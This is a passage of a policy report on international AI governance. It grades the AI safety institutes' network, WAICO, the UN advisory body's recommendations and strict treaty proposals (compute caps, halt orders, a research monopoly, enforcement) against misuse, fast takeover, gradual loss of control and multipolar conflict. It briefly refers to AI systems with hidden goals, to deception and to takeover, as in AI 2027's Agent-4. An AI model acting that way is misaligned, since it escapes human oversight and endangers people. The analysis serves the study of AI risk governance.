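The closest existing equivalent to the Safety Project is a network of government institutes that test AI. Governments founded it in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In San Diego in December 2025, its members confirmed a change of mandate and a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

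Members had run three joint tests by July 2025. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second, which examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third was the largest and tested agents. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. Two models acted as agents, two others judged their behaviour, and people checked those judgements.

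The agents did badly. In their best languages, the two models behaved safely in about 57% and 35% of cases, while the highest pass rates in an earlier test of ordinary conversation were around 99%. The comparison is rough, because the models and topics differed and the dataset was small. The judges were also unreliable, disagreeing with human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases, and they were more lenient in most languages.

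Britain led the cybersecurity strand, which used two open-source models. The participants say they were mainly studying how to test agents, rather than how safe these models were. The agents ran into faults in their virtual machines on 13–40% of the tasks they failed, so the tests may have understated their abilities. A government that relied on such a result could mistake a dangerous model for a harmless one, which is why research on testing methods matters.

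This is a small part of what Ho and colleagues proposed. The institutes compare and improve tests, which is the kind of safety research that requires the least access to models. They have no joint laboratory for developing safer training methods. In 2026, the network completed its first guide to good practice, meant for independent evaluators. The members also pursue national aims. The American institute will use the network to "advocate for U.S. interests", according to NIST (2026), the US standards agency.

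The joint tests share some expertise with poorer countries, but not much. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) finds that the participants are mostly high-income and that the leading institutes ran the models in every exercise. Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the agent test. Four institutes contributed substantially to that test's design without leading it, and Kenya was the only one of them that ran no models. A country can therefore help design an international test and still be unable to test a model by itself. Automated judging was also least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so countries where people speak those languages most need human reviewers.

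### China's cooperation organisation

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is closer to shared access. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish it as an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered there, according to *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. The agreement's stated aims are to promote international cooperation and governance, and to ensure that AI is beneficial, safe and fair. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Russia, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia among the founding members.

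The day after the signing, Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, which is a Chinese pledge and not a function of WAICO. He also called for keeping AI under human control and opposed stretching the idea of national security to cover AI, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026).

A month before the signing, *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* scored the plan on whether it had a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. WAICO got one point out of five, and the institutes' network got three. The signed agreement and the list of founders have since supplied some of what was missing, but the announcements don't cover who will pay or how members will vote.

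WAICO's stated aims overlap with the Collaborative's goal of spreading benefits, but its founders have not announced that it will buy or build frontier models, and they have not given it any of the protective tasks. It also lacks the Collaborative's precautions. WAICO's designers planned to admit any sovereign state, while Ho and colleagues might exclude states with non-peaceful aims from the Collaborative. This difference matters little while WAICO offers training and cooperation, but it would become very important if WAICO began to distribute powerful models. UNAIRO also focuses on development but would belong to the UN, as would the capacity network and global fund that a UN advisory body recommended in 2024.

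### Grades for the four scenarios

The grades apply to the designs as published. The existing network and WAICO would score lower.

| Function | Misuse | Fast takeover | Gradual loss of control | Multipolar conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint safety research | Named | Could serve | Could serve | Could serve, between AI systems |
| Shared access | Named | Could serve | Does not reach | Named, between states |

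Ho and colleagues say both designs are meant to address misuse. Joint research could produce safeguards that are harder to remove and tests that reveal a dangerous ability before a model is released. The Collaborative's defences would work even after release, mainly against cyberattacks. But a leak from the Collaborative could do more harm than its defences prevented.

To help against a fast takeover, joint research would have to produce results years in advance, and developers would have to apply them to their internal models. Some of the work might finish too late, but a reliable test for deception would be one of the most valuable tools to have in the first months of *AI 2027*. The case for shared access is weaker. Ho and colleagues hope the Collaborative's AI could help defend against "misaligned" systems, and early repairs could slow an AI that attacks computer networks. But a coalition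 that rents its AI from the leading developers would normally get a weaker model than their newest internal system, and that model might have the same hidden goals.

Researchers could help prevent a gradual loss of control by finding better ways to check work that people can no longer judge for themselves. The lenient judges in the network's test are a small example of Christiano's worry, because an evaluator who trusted them would have rated the agents safer than human reviewers did. But research would not remove the profit motive for handing decisions to machines, and shared access would probably lead more firms and governments to hand them over sooner.

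Research on how AI systems behave in groups could reduce harmful interactions among them, but it would not give rival governments a reason to stop racing. Shared access is labelled "named" because Ho and colleagues explicitly want a neutral coalition to make a race less dangerous. Neither WAICO nor the existing network of institutes is such a coalition. Xinhua and China Economic Review together name ten of WAICO's founding members, including China, and none of the ten belongs to the network.

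## What did the UN advisory body recommend in 2024, and against which risks?

In 2024, the United Nations' advisers on AI recommended a set of institutions meant to serve all 193 UN member states. By comparison, the network of national institutes has ten members, and 29 countries signed the agreement that founded WAICO.

The UN's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence had 39 members from 33 countries, chosen from more than 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. They came from governments, companies, universities and civil society, served in a personal capacity, and did not have to agree with every line they published. The body began work in October 2023, released an interim report that December, and published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024.

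None of the final report's seven recommendations would create a body that inspects developers, licenses models or takes charge in an emergency. The members considered recommending an international agency for AI but decided against it for now.

### The seven recommendations

- An international scientific panel would publish an annual report on AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties. It would also write quarterly digests on how AI could help meet the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030, and ad hoc reports on emerging issues.
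- A policy dialogue would bring governments, companies and civil society together twice a year to share good practice, make national rules more compatible, exchange information about serious incidents and discuss the panel's reports.
- A standards exchange would keep a register of definitions and standards for measuring AI systems, debate them, and identify gaps. It would leave the writing of standards to existing organisations.
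- A capacity development network would link training centres around the world. They would teach officials how to govern AI and give researchers and social entrepreneurs access to trainers, computing power and data.
- A global fund would help pay for shared computing, testing tools, safety solutions, datasets and a repository of models.
- A global data framework would set out principles for AI training data, common standards for recording where the data came from, and model agreements for sharing it.
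- An AI office in the UN Secretariat would support the other six, consult outside groups and advise the Secretary-General.

Two of the 24 tasks in these recommendations relate closely to the catastrophes considered here. The scientific panel's ad hoc reports would cover "the emergence of new risks", and the policy dialogue would let states voluntarily share incidents that "stretched or exceeded the capacity of State agencies to respond".

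Suppose criminals use an AI system to shut down a country's hospitals, and the national cyber agency cannot get them running again. Under the second recommendation, the government could tell other governments about the attack at the next dialogue. The dialogues would be held every six months, so the average wait would be three months. Other countries might then learn how to protect their own hospitals. But the government would have no duty to report the attack, nor would other governments have to help.

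An ad hoc report could appear before the next meeting. However, the advisory body expected the panel mainly to collect and explain other people's research, and did not propose giving it the power to demand unpublished data from companies. The panel would therefore have trouble writing about a danger that only one developer had seen.

A few other tasks relate somewhat to safety. For example, the fund could give small developers a "governance stack", meaning security and safety tests that come with the shared computers. This would encourage testing by developers who might otherwise skip it. It would have little effect on the largest developers, who have their own computers and will probably encounter new dangers first.

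### What happened to the interim functions

The interim report's central proposal was seven functions for international AI governance (United Nations, *UN AI Advisory Body calls for grounding artificial intelligence in universal principles*, 2023). In the final report, the members arrange these functions by "institutional hardness", roughly the amount of authority each would need. The table starts with the softest, and its matches are based on the wording of the two lists.

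| Interim function | Nearest final recommendation | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Scan for risks and build scientific consensus | Scientific panel | Kept |
| Make rules compatible and align them with norms | Policy dialogue | Kept, as discussion |
| Mediate standards, safety and risk management frameworks | Standards exchange | Softened to a register and a forum |
| Facilitate development and use, with a liability regime and cross-border training and testing of models | Shared computing and test environments | Kept in part, without the liability regime |
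| Collaborate on data, compute and talent for the development goals | Capacity network, global fund and data framework | Expanded |
| Reporting and peer review | Voluntary sharing of incidents | Softened |
| Elaborate norms, and secure compliance and accountability | None | Deferred |

The advisory body kept the softest function almost unchanged and dropped the hardest. It expanded collaboration on data, compute and talent, which was in the middle of the scale, into three of its seven recommendations.

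None of the seven recommendations provides for emergency response. It is also missing from the summary of the interim functions, but the members mention it when they explain which functions must wait. They group "response" with monitoring, verification, stabilisation and enforcement, and later include emergency responses among the powers that AI may someday make necessary.

The members attribute this caution to feedback on their interim report. States would need treaty obligations before the harder functions could be set up, and the case for giving such functions to an institution was "not yet made". Some of the international and civil society organisations they consulted disagreed and asked for a new entity with "muscle and teeth". Commenters also wanted more on data governance, so the members added a recommendation on it. The consultation moved the recommendations towards sharing and away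 from enforcement, although there was support for both.

### Asking who is at risk

The advisory body classifies AI risks by vulnerability, asking who could suffer harm, where, and who should be accountable for it. It does not rank the risks, and it calls a comprehensive and permanent list of them "a fool's errand." Its categories are individuals, politics and society, the economy, and the environment.

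Parts of the four scenarios appear in different categories. Terrorism and the escalation of conflicts come under politics and society, and the interaction of AI with chemical, biological and nuclear systems comes under the safety of individuals. The economic category includes concentrated power, dependence on technology and the overuse of AI, all of which could contribute to a gradual loss of control. It also includes the underuse of AI, which in that scenario would be closer to a protection than a harm.

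Starting from vulnerability is sensible when a harm falls unequally. If a biased hiring system rejects applicants from a minority, a regulator needs to know whom it rejects and which company chose to use it. The approach can also help with some kinds of misuse, since a hospital with old software and no security staff is an easier target. But almost everyone is vulnerable to an AI takeover or an engineered pandemic, so knowing who is at risk does not help a government choose a remedy. It would need to know who or what causes the catastrophe, how quickly it would happen, and what warning signs would come first.

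The advisory body's members met people who fear that AI could cause human extinction, and they cite the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on AI risk, which Ho and colleagues also cite in a footnote. The members say they do not know whether a utopian or a dystopian future is more likely, and they address only near-term opportunities and risks.

The advisory body comes closest to Christiano's slow scenario in a passage on accountability. Organisations increasingly leave decisions to algorithms that nobody fully understands. The people who chose to automate often remain legally responsible, but the ways of holding them to account may not keep up, so fewer and fewer people answer for the harm. The members want governance that adapts quickly enough to prevent this. Such governance would help when someone can show that a system did damage, but in Christiano's scenario good statistics mostly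 hide the damage, and courts can't assign responsibility for harm that nobody has noticed.

### The survey of 348 experts

The members also commissioned a survey, the AI Risk Global Pulse Check. In May 2024, 348 AI experts from 68 countries rated their concern that each of 14 kinds of harm would become substantially more serious or widespread over the next 18 months. The table gives the six highest results and the two lowest.

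| Kind of harm | Concerned or very concerned |
|---|---|
| Damage to the integrity of information, such as disinformation | 78% |
| Use of AI by states in armed conflict | 75% |
| Inequality from control over AI, such as concentrated wealth and power | 74% |
| Malicious use by non-state actors, such as crime and terrorism | 72% |
| Discrimination, particularly against marginalised communities | 67% |
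| Use by states that harms individuals, such as mass surveillance | 65% |
| Unintended autonomous actions, such as loss of human control | 42% |
| Unintended interactions among AI systems, such as flash crashes | 38% |

Loss of control came thirteenth out of fourteen, but 42% of the experts were still worried about it happening by November 2025, which is a large share for a date so near. An expert who expected AI to take over in 2032, or expected a gradual loss of control over twenty years, could truthfully have answered "not concerned". The survey is therefore good evidence of which harms these experts thought urgent in 2024, but not of which catastrophes they thought possible.

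The survey's organisers invited people from the networks of the UN's technology envoy and the advisory body, including participants in the body's discussions, and then added others to improve representation. A survey that started from the networks of AI safety researchers would probably have produced a different ranking. The body's members report that answers varied by region and gender.

Among the experts who were very concerned about unintended harm, one in six expected agentic systems to have some of the most surprising or significant effects on risk by 2025. About 16% of the sample was very concerned about autonomous actions and 11% about interactions among systems, so one in six would be between 9 and 16 people, depending on how far these groups overlapped. Two years after the survey, the UN's scientific panel made the growing independence of agents central to its warning about loss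 of control.

The low score for loss of control may help explain why no recommendation deals with it directly. War and terrorism have no recommendation either, even though they ranked second and fourth. The members discuss both in a separate box on security, where they urge states to finish a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, forbid AI from selecting and engaging targets on its own, and keep powerful systems away from terrorists throughout the systems' life cycle. None of the seven recommendations assigns anyone to check whether states do these things, and the AI office would focus on civilian uses.

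### A list against exclusion, fragmented rules and harm to rights

The members want to close three gaps, in representation, coordination and implementation. Their evidence for the first comes from seven international AI initiatives outside the UN, such as the OECD's AI principles and the declaration from the Bletchley Park summit. Seven countries had joined all of them, and 118 had joined none.

| UN regional group | Countries that had joined none of the seven |
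|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 0 of 29 |
| Eastern Europe | 1 of 23 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 25 of 33 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 44 of 54 |
| Africa | 48 of 54 |

Access to the technology is similarly unequal. None of the world's top 100 high-performance computing clusters was in a developing country, although the body's members warn that this is a rough indicator because most such clusters are of limited use for advanced AI. They estimate that closing the worst gaps in skills, computing and data would take $350 million to $1 billion a year, less than 1% of private investment in AI in 2023. The money would fund projects such as a small model that gives farmers advice in their own language.

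The advisory body recommended a standards exchange because work on AI standards is fragmented. Three groups of standards bodies had published 3 standards related to AI by 2018 and 117 by the middle of 2024, but they had no agreed definitions of common terms such as fairness, safety and transparency. The campaign group Global Partners Digital, which worked closely with the body's members, welcomed the project in *The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024) as a possible opening for the UN to lead coordination in a fractured field.

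The members say that their commitment to human rights applies to all seven recommendations. Of the five principles in the interim report, the one that bases AI governance on the UN Charter and human rights law got the strongest support from all groups. The tasks listed for the policy dialogue, the capacity network and the data framework all refer to rights.

This is strong evidence that the list mainly addresses exclusion, fragmented rules and harm to rights. These serious problems were already causing damage in 2024, but a body could solve all three without making any of the four scenarios much less likely. Even if every country had trained regulators, compatible standards and cheap computing, a developer could still lose control of an unreleased model.

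### Should an inclusive forum come first?

The members judge large institutions hard to build, but they write that the calculation may change "if or when risks become more acute". Light institutions might then not be enough, and AI might require harder functions, including verification, enforcement and emergency response.

Until then, the light institutions would prepare for an agency. The members suggest that safety standards could eventually give it something to monitor and verify. They also propose that participants in the dialogue debate tougher rules, such as a ban on developing AI systems that nobody can contain or control. This ban, mentioned in a footnote, would be the report's most direct response to an AI takeover.

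The advisory body makes its best argument for including every country in another footnote. If states ever agree on red lines for AI, perhaps comparable to the ban on human cloning, these will be enforceable only if every country accepts them and someone monitors compliance. Countries that had no part in writing a rule may see little reason to obey it. A developer could move to one of them, just as one uncertified country could undermine the certification scheme of Trager and colleagues.

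How much broad membership matters depends on the catastrophe. To keep a dangerous model from criminals, nearly every country with a capable developer has to regulate, because a model released carelessly in one country can be used anywhere. Cheaper training will increase the number of such countries, so an inclusive forum is worth having to prevent misuse. In a race between the United States and China, however, a verifiable agreement to slow down would work for a while without the other 191 UN members, and cooperation among those 191 would not stop the race if the two failed to agree. Most of the 118 countries that had joined none of the initiatives would not be making the decisions that matter in the first months of *AI 2027*.

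A forum open to all can also lose the support of its most important member, as US opposition to the scientific panel suggests. The smaller meetings also lost some supporters. China, Brazil and Ireland endorsed the Bletchley declaration in November 2023 but not the ministerial statement from the Seoul summit six months later. A permanent UN meeting at least allows governments that leave to return later.

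The weakest part of the plan is its condition for creating a stronger institution. The advisory body's members do not specify what would count as an acute risk or who would decide that the condition had been met. In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain's committee has the same trouble with Agent-4. A scientific panel could advise governments that the condition had been met, but governments would only then begin to negotiate a treaty.

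In the members' own historical examples, institutions came after the danger. The world wars led to the modern international system, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons led to regimes to limit their spread. The members regret that the world understood "only belatedly" that climate change needed a collective approach, and they hope to do better with AI. Yet waiting for AI risks to become acute repeats this pattern. Waiting might work for misuse, if the first attacks are small, but after a successful takeover there would be no opportunity to learn from it.

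The scientific panel published its first report in July 2026, nearly two years after the advisory body recommended creating it. The length of tasks that AI systems can complete would have grown about eightfold in that time if it doubled every seven months, the slower of the rates the panel cites. An agency with inspectors would surely take longer to negotiate than a light institution like the panel.

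The members could reasonably reply that a proposal for such an agency would have failed in 2024 and might have led states to reject the panel too. That is a good argument for building the panel first. But the members could still have recommended that states start preparing a treaty or define in advance which findings would reopen the question of an agency, since neither step would have required a large institution.

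### What states adopted

The advisory body released its final report on 19 September 2024 (United Nations, *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals*, 2024). On 22 September, heads of state adopted the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation, by consensus (slides in United Nations, *Governing AI for Humanity*). The OECD's *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (HLAB-AI)* says the body's recommendations inspired the states that adopted the Compact. Three days was too little time for the final report to change the Compact much, so the recommendations probably influenced it through the interim report and the consultations.

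In the Compact, states committed to creating a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly established both in August 2025 through resolution 79/325. The two correspond to the first two of the seven recommendations. The panel's thematic briefs could serve the same purpose as the ad hoc reports on new risks.

The first Global Dialogue, held in Geneva in July 2026, gave governments a chance to discuss the panel's findings. Delegations came from 163 countries, more than twice the 75 that had joined at least one of the seven earlier initiatives. Sending a delegation is a smaller commitment than endorsing a set of principles, but the meeting was clear progress on representation, the gap the members documented most thoroughly. Attendance does not show whether those governments would act together on a warning.

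Two months later, the leaders who signed the Finnish and Norwegian call for control of frontier AI asked UN members to consider another international body, apparently because they did not think scheduled meetings and voluntary reports would be enough. The proposed body resembles the stronger institution that the advisory body had postponed. It would convene governments when AI reached certain capability levels, which are a rough version of the trigger that was missing in 2024.

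### How the recommendations grade

This report rates the seven recommendations "could serve" against misuse. The body's members worry about criminals and terrorists, and malicious use ranked near the top in their survey, but they leave prevention to national controls outside the recommendations. The panel could persuade governments that a model needs safeguards, and the capacity network could train the regulators who would require them. Sharing information about incidents might help defenders stop a second cyberattack, but it would be much less useful against a pathogen that is already spreading.

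The grade for a fast takeover is "does not reach". Assessment on its own earned a better grade because a scientific panel could contribute years in advance if states turned its findings into binding rules. The advisory body's recommendations include no way to make such rules or check compliance with them. Once the nine months of *AI 2027* began, only one or two dialogues might take place before the end, and OpenBrain's government would be free to say nothing at them.

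Gradual loss of control is rated "could serve". This scenario leaves time for reports and meetings, and the members already see that responsibility disappears when people automate decisions. In the footnote on tougher rules, they mention a possible requirement that the consequences of every AI system be traceable to someone legally responsible. Such a rule would keep a person answerable for each delegated decision, though not necessarily able to understand or reverse it. The fund and the network would increase the risk if they helped governments adopt AI faster than those governments learned to supervise it.

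Multipolar conflict is graded "named", but only for rivalry between states. The members want to avert AI arms races, and they expect cooperation on training and computing to reduce geopolitical competition. They also hope that regular dialogue will build relationships and lines of communication for times of crisis. Dialogue would help only modestly, because diplomats who know each other may correct a misunderstanding but cannot verify what is happening in a rival's data centre. No recommendation addresses harmful interactions among AI systems, the risk that worried the surveyed experts least.

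## Which proposals are written for a takeover by superintelligent AI?

The UN advisory body put its most direct answer to an AI takeover, a ban on systems that nobody can contain, in a footnote. Others who propose institutions start from the risk of a takeover by superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Most of them fear that it could permanently take power from people and perhaps kill everyone.

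Nobody could learn from a successful takeover and do better next time, so an institution meant to prevent one has to act before anyone can prove that a system is dangerous.

### Five designs

*Governance of superintelligence*, published by OpenAI's Altman, Brockman and Sutskever in May 2023, proposes the mildest design, an international authority modelled on the IAEA. A week earlier, Altman had asked the US Congress for a national licensing agency, according to Quartz's *OpenAI sees the IAEA as the future model*. The international authority would oversee any project above some threshold of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how they deployed and secured their models. Companies could adopt parts of this voluntarily, and individual countries could follow. The proposal does not specify the threshold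 or the penalties.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes adding the power to stop a project. Its "conditional AI safety treaty" would ideally cover civilian and military models above a training threshold set by national AI safety institutes. Public auditors with access to a model's inner workings would test it at intervals during development. If the institutes judged that the model posed an unacceptable risk of loss of control, other malfunctions or misuse, governments would have to make the developer pause. The treaty would need both the United States and China. It sets no penalty for a government that refuses to enforce a pause.

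How strict this treaty is depends on how much proof of safety the institutes require. Scholefield and colleagues want the institutes to be convinced that a model is acceptable, but they also cite the British institute's view that tests cannot currently certify a system as safe. If the institutes insisted on real assurance, they would have to pause every model above the threshold, which would amount to a ban. OpenBrain, the company in *AI 2027*, would have been allowed to keep using Agent-4 if a pause required clear evidence of danger.

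*A Narrow Path* (Miotti, Bilge and colleagues, 2024) proposes that countries immediately pass laws and create institutions to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. International institutions would then keep these controls from collapsing because of rivalry between states or because somebody broke away. Each country could act without waiting for a treaty, but a country that stopped alone would gain little time.

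Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, and have drafted a complete treaty. Its main rules are:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations, or use more than 10²³ to retrain an existing one.
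- For training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, the developer must submit its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing.
- Owners must keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored facility.
- Members must ban research that would make general AI more capable or the treaty harder to verify.

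An Executive Council, with only the United States and China as members at first, would decide policy by consensus. A technical body under it could order a pause if a training run produced worrying results. Violators could face extra monitoring, the loss of their chips, sanctions and, as a last resort, military attacks on their data centres.

The upper limit is 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold that several governments have used for extra scrutiny. It is also below the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Scher and colleagues think the halt might last decades, because they doubt that researchers will soon learn to make superintelligence safe. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a MIRI researcher objects that plans for American companies to race ahead of China leave only a couple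 of months to solve every safety problem.

The Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed in 2023, would impose a moratorium on developing advanced AI everywhere except in a single international laboratory. Scholefield and colleagues report that in a related plan by Miotti and Wasil, the laboratory's monopoly starts at 10²⁴ operations. They also describe a treaty by Tolga Bilge under which only a joint laboratory may go above 10²³ operations, and even it may not go above 2.5 × 10²⁵.

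| Design | Threshold | Who decides | What developers could still build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman and colleagues | Capability or computing power, level open | An international authority | Superintelligence, under inspection |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Computing power, level set by the institutes | Safety institutes, with governments enforcing | Any model the institutes accept |
| *A Narrow Path* | Measured mainly by training computation | National governments, then international institutions | AI short of superintelligence, for 20 years |
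| Scher and colleagues | 10²² for approval, 10²⁴ for the ban | The United States and China, by consensus | Small models, and larger ones with special permission |
| MAGIC | 10²⁴ in one version | The consortium | Smaller models, with advanced AI only in the joint laboratory |

The agreement among these designs is less impressive than it looks, because Miotti co-wrote both *A Narrow Path* and MAGIC, and Bilge also co-wrote *A Narrow Path*.

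### Functions the general lists leave out

The strict designs contain four functions that appear neither among Ho and colleagues' eight nor in the UN advisory body's recommendations: prohibiting development, ordering a halt, holding a monopoly on dangerous research, and using force against non-members. (A few proposals in the Institute for Law & AI survey do mention force.)

The argument for **prohibition** is that nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but a rule that waited for a dangerous ability to appear might take effect only after someone had built a system that nobody could stop. They therefore limit computation, which inspectors can measure in advance. Under their draft, anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence.

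A **halt order** stops a training run already under way, whereas trade sanctions take months to have an effect. The dispute is over how much evidence a halt order should require. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal by Luca Righetti for tests that would convince any policymaker, such as a randomised trial of whether a model helps non-experts make a biological weapon. That standard is sensible for misuse, but there is no comparable trial for a takeover, because the convincing result would be the takeover itself. Miotti and Wasil would instead require developers to provide evidence of safety, although they admit that nobody can yet fully explain how a model reaches its conclusions.

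Part of the argument for a **monopoly** is that fewer projects mean fewer chances to lose control of an AI system. Suppose, for illustration, that each advanced project has a 5% chance of losing control, and that the failures are independent. The chance that at least one of *n* projects fails is then 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 5% for one project and about 40% for ten. Real failures would not be independent, because developers copy one another's methods. A single project might also have a lower risk of failure, because it would have no competitor to hurry it.

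**Enforcement against non-members** is part of these proposals because a treaty on superintelligence can tolerate very little failure. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea built nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet people still generally credit that treaty with keeping the number of nuclear states down. A treaty on superintelligence with four such exceptions would have failed. The trade and chip restrictions proposed by Trager and colleagues and by Belfield also put pressure on non-members, but they only make AI development more expensive. Under the MIRI draft, members could physically stop it. According to MIRI's *Summary*, members would not have to attack anyone themselves, but they would have to assist, or at least not impede, "reasonable measures" by others.

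Altman and colleagues also worry about superintelligence, but the authority they propose has none of these four functions. They argue that because the benefits are so large, the cost of building it falls every year, and the number of builders is growing rapidly, stopping it would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and even that might fail. Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, agrees that building superintelligence will get easier, but concludes that governments must ban its development while they can still detect it. They disagree about whether a ban could work, and Altman and his colleagues, as founders of OpenAI, also had a commercial interest in the answer.

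### Can a threshold keep up with better methods?

Nobody knows how much computation makes a model dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues found proposed thresholds for international regulation that differ by a factor of ten thousand. The lowest, 10²¹ operations, is in Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), and the highest, 10²⁵, is from the campaign group PauseAI.

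The MIRI limits would also weaken as training becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year, or a hundredfold in a little over four years. By then, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would fall outside their ban, and after another four years its developer would not have to report it.

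The hardware that the treaty lets people keep without monitoring would become a problem sooner. Sixteen H100s can perform about 5 × 10²³ operations in a year. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, then after four years the same hardware could do in a year what would take about 4 × 10²⁵ operations with 2025 methods, ten times what DeepSeek used for R1. Training on that scale without permission would break the treaty, but inspectors would have no routine reason to visit the site.

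Scher and colleagues would therefore ban research that produces better methods. They call such bans "normally a bad idea", but see no other way to make the threshold last. They estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to interview many of them. Whistleblowers could get asylum abroad. Inspectors would also check that larger training runs used only techniques from an approved list. The head of the technical body could immediately lower the thresholds for 30 days.

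Even a partly effective research ban would help a lot. If it reduced the yearly improvement from threefold to 1.3-fold, the hundredfold gain would take about 17 years instead of four. The greater danger is a sudden discovery. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation about sevenfold by itself. They admit that a few researchers with ordinary computers could work on a new approach without attracting attention.

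The plan in Scher and colleagues' November 2025 draft depends on halting development before AI can do most AI research. After that point, governments would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones, which would require much more intrusive inspections. When the UN's scientific panel published its report in July 2026, AI was reportedly already writing most of developers' new code. Writing code is only part of research, but there may be less time left than the draft assumes.

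### Could enforcement start a war?

Under the MIRI draft, any member with credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence, or is about to, could take "Protective Actions" such as sabotaging the project by cyberattack, seizing chips, or striking data centres with military force. Except in emergencies, the member would first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It would have to publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping, and it could not annex territory. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

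Scher and colleagues cite the sabotage of Iran's centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. But the United States and China, unlike Iran and Iraq, have nuclear weapons, and neither is likely to treat an attack on its largest data centre as lawful enforcement of a treaty.

The inspection procedure could make an attack more likely. Inspecting a suspected secret site requires the Council's consensus, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection on its own territory. The other government would still have its intelligence services and its inspectors at declared sites, but no agreed way to look inside the suspected site. If it misread satellite images, it might bomb an ordinary data centre. The automated war in Critch's story also starts with a false alarm.

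Scher and colleagues reply that states would attack a project they saw as a mortal threat with or without a treaty, and that written rules would make the deterrent clearer and its abuse easier to recognise. They also set short deadlines, hoping that governments will wait for a ruling before they act. An accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. The Council would review every attack afterwards, but either founding member could block a finding against itself.

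These replies are reasonable for a small state or a company outside the treaty, which two great powers could stop without much risk of a wider war. Between the two powers, threatening force helps only if neither has to use it. Removing the veto over inspections would be a more useful protection than adding another rule about air strikes, though it would also make either government less willing to sign the treaty.

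### Who controls the monopoly?

A single laboratory would end the race between developers, but an AI takeover could still begin inside it. The designs differ in how well they guard against this. Bilge's upper limit would apply to the joint laboratory as well as to everyone else. Scholefield and colleagues would not exempt an international institute, so its models would have to pass the same audits as a company's. MAGIC relies more on its builders being careful. Whoever ran the laboratory could also try to use its AI to seize power.

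The MIRI draft has no joint laboratory at first, although Scher and colleagues mention a "globally-monitored AI development project" as a possible condition for lifting the halt. The draft instead concentrates political power in the United States and China, each of which could veto any decision of the technical body. Any amendment the two agreed on would take effect without a vote by the other members, who could only make recommendations. A country such as Germany or Kenya could therefore be bound by terms it had not agreed to when it joined. The draft also lets governments monitor where AI researchers work, a power that an authoritarian government could easily misuse.

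Scher and colleagues accept that their plan creates some risk of authoritarianism, and suggest limiting the inspectors' powers and making their work transparent. But they think the present course is worse. They estimate that one to ten people might control a superintelligence if a company built one that obeyed its makers. Their reply is strong for someone who expects superintelligence within a few years. Someone who supports the plan but thinks superintelligence is fifty years away would be accepting decades of surveillance for a danger that better-informed people could deal with later.

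In *New report*, a LessWrong discussion of the draft treaty, one participant answers the objection that the treaty has no exit plan by saying that the governing body can relax the rules once researchers argue credibly that a system is safe. But the consensus rule makes the treaty as hard to end as to weaken. If China became convinced that a system was safe and the United States did not, either the halt would continue or China would leave.

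### What a halt would do in the other scenarios

Unlike any function on the general-purpose lists, all four of these are rated "named" for a fast takeover, because their designers had a takeover in mind and the functions could take effect before the dangerous system exists. If OpenBrain had been unable to train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, its committee would probably never have had to vote on Agent-4.

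| Function | Misuse | Fast takeover | Gradual loss of control | Multipolar conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibit development | Named | Named | Could serve | Named, between states |
| Order a halt | Named | Named | Does not reach | Could serve |
| Hold a research monopoly | Could serve | Named | Does not reach | Could serve |
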